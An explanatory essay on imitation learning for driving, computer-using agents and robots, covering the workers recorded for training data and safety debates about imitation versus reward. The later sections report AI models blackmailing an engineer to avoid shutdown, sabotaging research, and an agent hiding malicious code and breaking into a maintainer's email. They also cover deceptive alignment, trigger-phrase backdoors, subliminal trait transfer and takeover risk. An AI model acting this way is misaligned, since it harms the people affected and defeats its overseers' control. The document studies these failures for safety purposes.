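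Human driving is easier to record than laundry folding because the human and the AI system control the same machine, a car. Even so, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reported that 30 million examples were not enough for behaviour cloning to handle complex driving at Waymo, Google's sister company. Pomerleau had shifted camera images to teach ALVINN to return to the middle of the road. Bansal and colleagues similarly altered recorded drives so that the car went off course or hit something, and they added penalties for such events to the training loss.

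*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Dangerous situations are rare in such data. If one type occurs once in 10,000 segments, the 6.4 million training segments contain only about 640 examples of it, and the drivers may have reacted badly in some of them.

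The combined method maximises

expected total reward + λ × average log π(recorded action)

where λ sets the weight given to copying. The reward covers only safety. It falls below zero when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road, and keeps falling as the gap shrinks. The car learns everything else about normal driving from the recordings. In familiar situations both terms guide the policy, while in unfamiliar ones it depends mainly on the reward.

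The researchers found hard cases by training another model to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss if an existing Waymo planner drove them again. On the hardest 1%, the combined method collided or left the road over 38% less often than imitation alone, and 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone. Without human examples, the car also swerved and accelerated abruptly. Behaviour cloning became much worse when trained only on the hardest 1% of segments, but the combined method still worked well.

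In these simulated drives, all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A recorded driver would not brake if the car pulled out in front, so some of the collisions might not have happened on a real road. The recorded drivers also could not react badly to a strange manoeuvre, which may have hidden other failures.

Waymo has since described training that combines these signals on a larger scale. In 2025, its researchers reported that models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving predicted traffic better with more computing, following a power law. Later that year, the company said it uses large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car. It also described a critic that flags poor driving in the records, and a simulator in which the driving model is trained with rewards.

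### Learning to use a computer

A computer-using agent works from images of the screen and outputs clicks and key presses. Recording a person doing the same work captures these actions exactly, and the agent can repeat them without a robot body. But the recording doesn't include the reason for each click, or anything the person read on paper or remembered from a meeting.

OpenCUA, an open project from 2025, published more than 20,000 recorded tasks from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. Its software reduces a raw log to a shorter list of actions, for example by combining a series of key presses into one instruction to type a word. It then pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it picks a screenshot from before the pointer started moving. A screenshot from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer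 is, which would be another case of causal confusion.

To supply the missing reasons, the project had a language model explain each step and point out the person's mistakes. These explanations are plausible but may not match what the person was thinking. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this data completed about a third of the tasks in OSWorld, a test that uses real desktop programs.

Computer-using agents have since begun to learn from their own practice as well as from human recordings. A program can often check whether an agent saved the right file or changed the right setting, and developers can run many virtual computers at once and reset them instantly. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2, also from 2025, on long tasks of this kind using reinforcement learning. Reflection trained Beam similarly for work in a terminal. A robot that has spilled coffee beans can't start again so easily,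 which is one reason human recordings remain more important for physical work.

### The people in the recordings

At a textile factory in Karur, an NPR reporter met Shoba Kirubakaran, a 40-year-old worker who was wearing a camera on her head while she packed aprons. It was the third time someone had told her to wear one. She learned from the reporter that the recordings were meant to train robots to do her job, and said nobody had told her anything about it.

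Kirubakaran works six days a week, from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., and earns $90 a month. That is a little under 40 cents an hour, counting breaks. People who film themselves at home can earn much more per hour. Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* describes a woman in Chennai who gets 250 rupees (just over $2) for each hour of video of her housework. At that rate, pay for the 50,000 hours in the largest of the video studies would total a little over $100,000.

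NPR found that many workers, like Kirubakaran, appear to have been given no explanation or real choice. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, which studies technology's effects on people, called the practice "exploitation of labor". Self-employed workers may find it easier to refuse, but they can have other complaints. Kava and Sigamany report in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that the American staffing company Instawork pays stallholders to wear head cameras, and that workers there complained of shifting pay.

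Ravi Shankar, the chief executive of Objectways, told NPR that robots would probably cost more than human workers in India. He said Indian clients want robots for jobs they struggle to fill, such as tapping rubber trees, dusting remote solar panels and removing the stems from chillies. Kapoor expects robots to remain more expensive than people there for now. This addresses part of the worry about jobs in India, but not the complaint about consent. Objectways also sells recordings to foreign clients, and wages are higher in many of the countries where those clients might use robots.

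In November 2026, Shao reported on Memories.ai, a San Francisco company that pays gig workers around the world to record tasks such as preparing food, stocking shelves and repairing equipment. The workers can wear its camera, which weighs less than 45 grams, on the head, chest or wrist. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in its first month of testing, and it aims to pass 10 million by March 2027.

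These workers sign up for paid recording tasks, so their position is clearer than Kirubakaran's. But their cameras can record colleagues and passers-by who haven't agreed to be recorded. Memories.ai says its customers include three of the five leading AI laboratories, but it won't name them, citing confidentiality agreements. The people who make the recordings may therefore never learn whose models they helped train.

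## Is a system that imitates people safer than one that pursues rewards?

A cleaning robot rewarded for leaving no visible dust might learn to push the dust under a rug, while one that copies human cleaners should do so only about as often as they did. Some researchers therefore think imitation is a safer way to build very capable systems. Their argument is weaker when the model copies people slightly inaccurately, or when it learns things from the examples beyond the actions they show.

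### The copycat

In *Against mimicry*, an early essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, considered a simple "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano liked this because it rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

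Christiano notes that a system that predicts a person's actions can still use ordinary AI techniques to get a job done. A planning algorithm, for example, might help it predict which plan the person will follow. The user may also have information that the AI lacks. Christiano expected the predictor to work well enough using its own sensors, although in the driving examples, missing information sometimes made good imitation impossible.

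*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI system trained only to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training that makes the imitation more accurate should make this outcome less likely. The argument covers only extinction, and it does not apply to most leading language models, because they are later trained with rewards.

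### When the copy is nearly right

Christiano eventually rejected simple imitation because a machine usually can't do everything a person does in the same way. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the rest. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs 10 seconds to stack them.

By many measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. If it does, KL(robot‖person) is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The log loss is infinite whatever the robot does, so it doesn't help. The user would prefer slow stacking, so a robot that never does anything the user wouldn't do is not quite what the user wants.

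One remedy is to have people rate how well an attempt reproduces the intended behaviour and train the robot to get high ratings, but this brings back a score that the robot could game. Christiano proposed another in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. It builds on adversarial imitation, in which an AI system tries to pass for a person and a second system, the evaluator, tries to tell them apart. Christiano adds that the person also tries to pass for the AI while still completing the task. In the blocks example, the person would learn to stack them in 10 seconds, and the robot could then copy that.

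This process doesn't reward the AI for any effect on the outside world, so Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But the person and the AI must share some method of doing the task. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the person cannot teach the robot to cross a room, even though each could cross it alone. The person also needs to understand how the evaluator distinguishes the AI's behavior from their own, which may be hard if the evaluator is a large neural network.

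### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that sometimes hands a decision back to the demonstrator. It starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a weight for how plausible it is. At every step, it does the following:

1. Rank the policies by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
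2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to act, and use the answer to update the weights.

Suppose the imitator keeps two policies for a driver. One brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1, while the other brakes with probability 0.6 and coasts with probability 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes 60% of the time, coasts 10% and asks the remaining 30%. It would never ask if the two policies agreed exactly, and would always ask if each were certain of a different action.

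Most theorems about imitation assume that the learner can start again after a failure, and that no failure costs more than some fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues assume neither. They prove that the imitator asks less and less often, and that any event unlikely enough with the demonstrator in control also remains unlikely with the imitator in control. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator's true policy is on the list.
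- The designers set α well below the true policy's starting weight, which they have to estimate.
- The demonstrator is always available to take over.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The list of candidate policies can be infinite. If α is a hundredth of the true policy's starting weight, the imitator keeps the true policy at every step with probability at least 99%. The guarantee about unlikely events applies only when this happens.

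The guarantee is too weak to certify a real system. Even in a favourable case, with two possible actions, a true policy that starts with half the total weight, and α = 0.005, the limit on how often the imitator asks would let it ask at every step for nearly a billion steps. The limit on the probability of a bad event is below 100%, even for a single decision, only if the demonstrator would cause that event less than about once in 10^428 tries.

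These are worst cases, and the imitator did much better in a small simulation. It stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The list contained about half a million policies. Each of the 20 runs lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any of them.

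In the simulation, the imitator's candidate policies included the true one, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic when imitating a real person. This matters for safety because the imitator asks for help only when its candidates disagree. If they all share a mistake, it will act without asking.

### Could a copy have goals of its own?

People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well may have to do something like planning itself. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that this could be dangerous, because the model is unlikely to learn exactly the same planning process. A person might plan only for the next few months, while the model learns to plan without a time limit. Planning without that limit could favor gaining money or control over other people, because both are useful for almost any goal. Krueger is unsure how serious the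 problem is, since small mistakes in copying may be harmless and designers could choose models that are less able to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that people behave very differently from unlimited planners. Even in great efforts, such as making ever smaller computer chips, people don't take over the world first to make sure they succeed. If a small change would turn the wrong planner into the right one, training would probably make that change. The reply is good for situations like those in the recordings, where the wrong planner would make visible errors. It is weaker for unfamiliar situations, where training has never tested the two planners against each other.

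In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues raised a related worry, called deceptive alignment. Part of the network might have its own goal and produce good imitations only during training, to keep training from changing that goal. Once the system is in use, that part would act on the goal.

One reason to doubt this, according to Cohen and Hutter, is that a part of the network that exists to improve predictions does not need to represent its outputs as affecting anything after the prediction is finished. The network may contain many facts about the world, including how developers train AI, without representing its outputs as a way to change that world.

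Their other reason is that the deceptive part of the network would do almost nothing during training. A different part would have to work out what a person would do, and the deceptive part would only approve each answer, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and they offer no experiment to support it.

### People deceive and seek power too

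An accurate copy of a person has that person's faults. If the average demonstrator would misuse access to a bank account once in 10,000 opportunities, a faithful copy with a million opportunities a day would misuse it about 100 times a day. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* pointed out that people may also behave worse than usual in extreme circumstances. Their imitations could do the same.

The reply about extinction doesn't cover these smaller harms. Developers can reduce them much as employers do, by choosing demonstrators carefully, discarding bad examples and limiting what the system can access. These precautions are harder to apply to pretraining text, which includes novels about computers that kill people.

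Cohen and Hutter consider a model continuing a story about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world. They argue that no human author knows how to take over the world, so a model imitating one could describe the takeover but not supply a working plan. But many authors could write an effective blackmail letter, so a model imitating them could too.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why older Anthropic models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had been mostly ordinary conversations, with no examples of tool use, so in this unfamiliar situation the models fell back on pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In another scenario, about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a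 name other than Claude.

### Can imitation keep up?

A safe imitator will not replace systems trained with rewards if it is much less capable. Christiano's proposed answer was to imitate a person who has help from AI. This later became known as iterated amplification, and it works roughly like this:

1. Train an assistant to imitate a person on small tasks.
2. Give the person a harder task, and let them split it into parts and hand these to copies of the assistant.
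3. Train a new assistant to imitate what the person and the copies produced together.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new assistant.

If a person can coordinate ten assistants, after three rounds one assistant might do the work of a thousand original ones. In each round the model imitates a process that a person directs, so in theory it becomes more capable without pursuing a score. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person, and the models learned to solve them.

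Real tasks may not divide so neatly, and small errors can build up across the parts, as they do over the steps of a long task. The person therefore needs ways to check the work as well as divide it.

Most developers have instead relied increasingly on rewards, and Christiano has become much more worried. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

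The danger comes partly from training that rewards high scores. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it gives a model an incentive to score well instead of teaching it to help people. In a later interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. According to the interview's introduction, he expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

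In the lecture, Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. As Field describes it, the agent put malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and broke into the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

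One would expect this behavior from a system that puts finishing the task above everything else. But people also invent supporters and hide what they have done, and they write about it online. The agent could well have learned how to do these things through imitation, even if a reward may have given it a reason to do them.

### What else does a demonstration teach?

The argument that imitation is safer assumes that a model trained on examples of an act learns only that act. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that it may learn much more. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing else harmful.

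The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and its answers sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave people. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried, and even the most affected model usually answered normally.

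Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the flawed code was identical, the model must have learned something from the context of the request. A plausible explanation is that the original examples show an assistant willing to harm its user, and the model learned that general trait. Inverse reinforcement learning faces a similar ambiguity, because the same recorded act is consistent with many motives.

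In a further experiment, the examples contained flawed code only after a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so anyone who tested it without the phrase would have missed the problem.

### Traits hidden in ordinary data

A reviewer could find and remove flawed code, but traits can also pass through data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), showed this with number sequences. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write the sequences, and removed any that contained anything besides numbers. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these sequences, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour could pass in a similar way from one model to another trained on its output.

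The student model may pick up the teacher model's trait because both began with the same weights. Giving the teacher a new trait changes its outputs slightly on every subject, including numbers. When the student learns to reproduce those outputs, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and it acquires some of the trait. In the experiments, traits did not transfer between models that had started from different weights.

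Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that shared weights help a great deal but are not essential. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, and compared how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal with the likelihood for control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students scored above every control, and the median increase among those that did.

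| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these shares was well above chance, although the typical effect between different models was small. Tang and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text.

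Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. The researchers made new sequences by drawing numbers at random, with each number as common as in the teacher's output. In Pythia, these sequences kept 40–92% of the effect, so the teacher's preference had somehow changed how often it produced each number. In OLMo, they kept only 5–36%.

The transfer also occurred in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text, so there is no teacher text to filter. A few hundred short texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. Leaving animal names out of the training loss reduced the transfer sharply but did not eliminate it.

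These were very small models with harmless preferences, and none of the teachers was human. A person shares no weights with a student model, so there is less reason to expect the effect from human demonstrations. But models now write most of the demonstrations that other models learn from. Checking each example for harmful content may not be enough, so developers also need to know about the model that wrote it.

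### Teaching the reasons for an action

If examples can accidentally teach a model a bad general trait, developers may be able to use them to teach a good one. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

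The researchers then had a model write new responses while following instructions to think carefully about ethics and honesty, and removed the instructions before training. The model also resisted the temptation in these responses, but it explained why more often. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

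However, training on situations so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model did better on the test without behaving much better in general, so the test became less useful as a warning.

The method that carried over best used quite different examples, in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. These examples worked as well on the original tests as the largest set of situations resembling those tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and they gave the best overall result in the audits. Most of the benefit came from having Claude revise each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

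An explanation gives the model more to imitate than the action alone. There are many possible reasons for not blackmailing someone, including not having noticed the opportunity, and a paragraph about why blackmail is wrong rules out most of them. But a model trained to predict that paragraph could learn to write it without acting on it. The behavioural tests suggest that the model learned more than how to write such paragraphs, though Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test.

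They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training a model on documents about well-behaved AI gave much the same results in realistic tests as training it on documents about badly behaved AI. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so either result may depend on those details.

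In December 2026, Anthropic researcher Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on larger models. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public tests already existed for all ten problems, so the agents could measure whether each attempt had worked. A developer who doesn't yet know what a model has picked up from its demonstrations has no such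 test to use.
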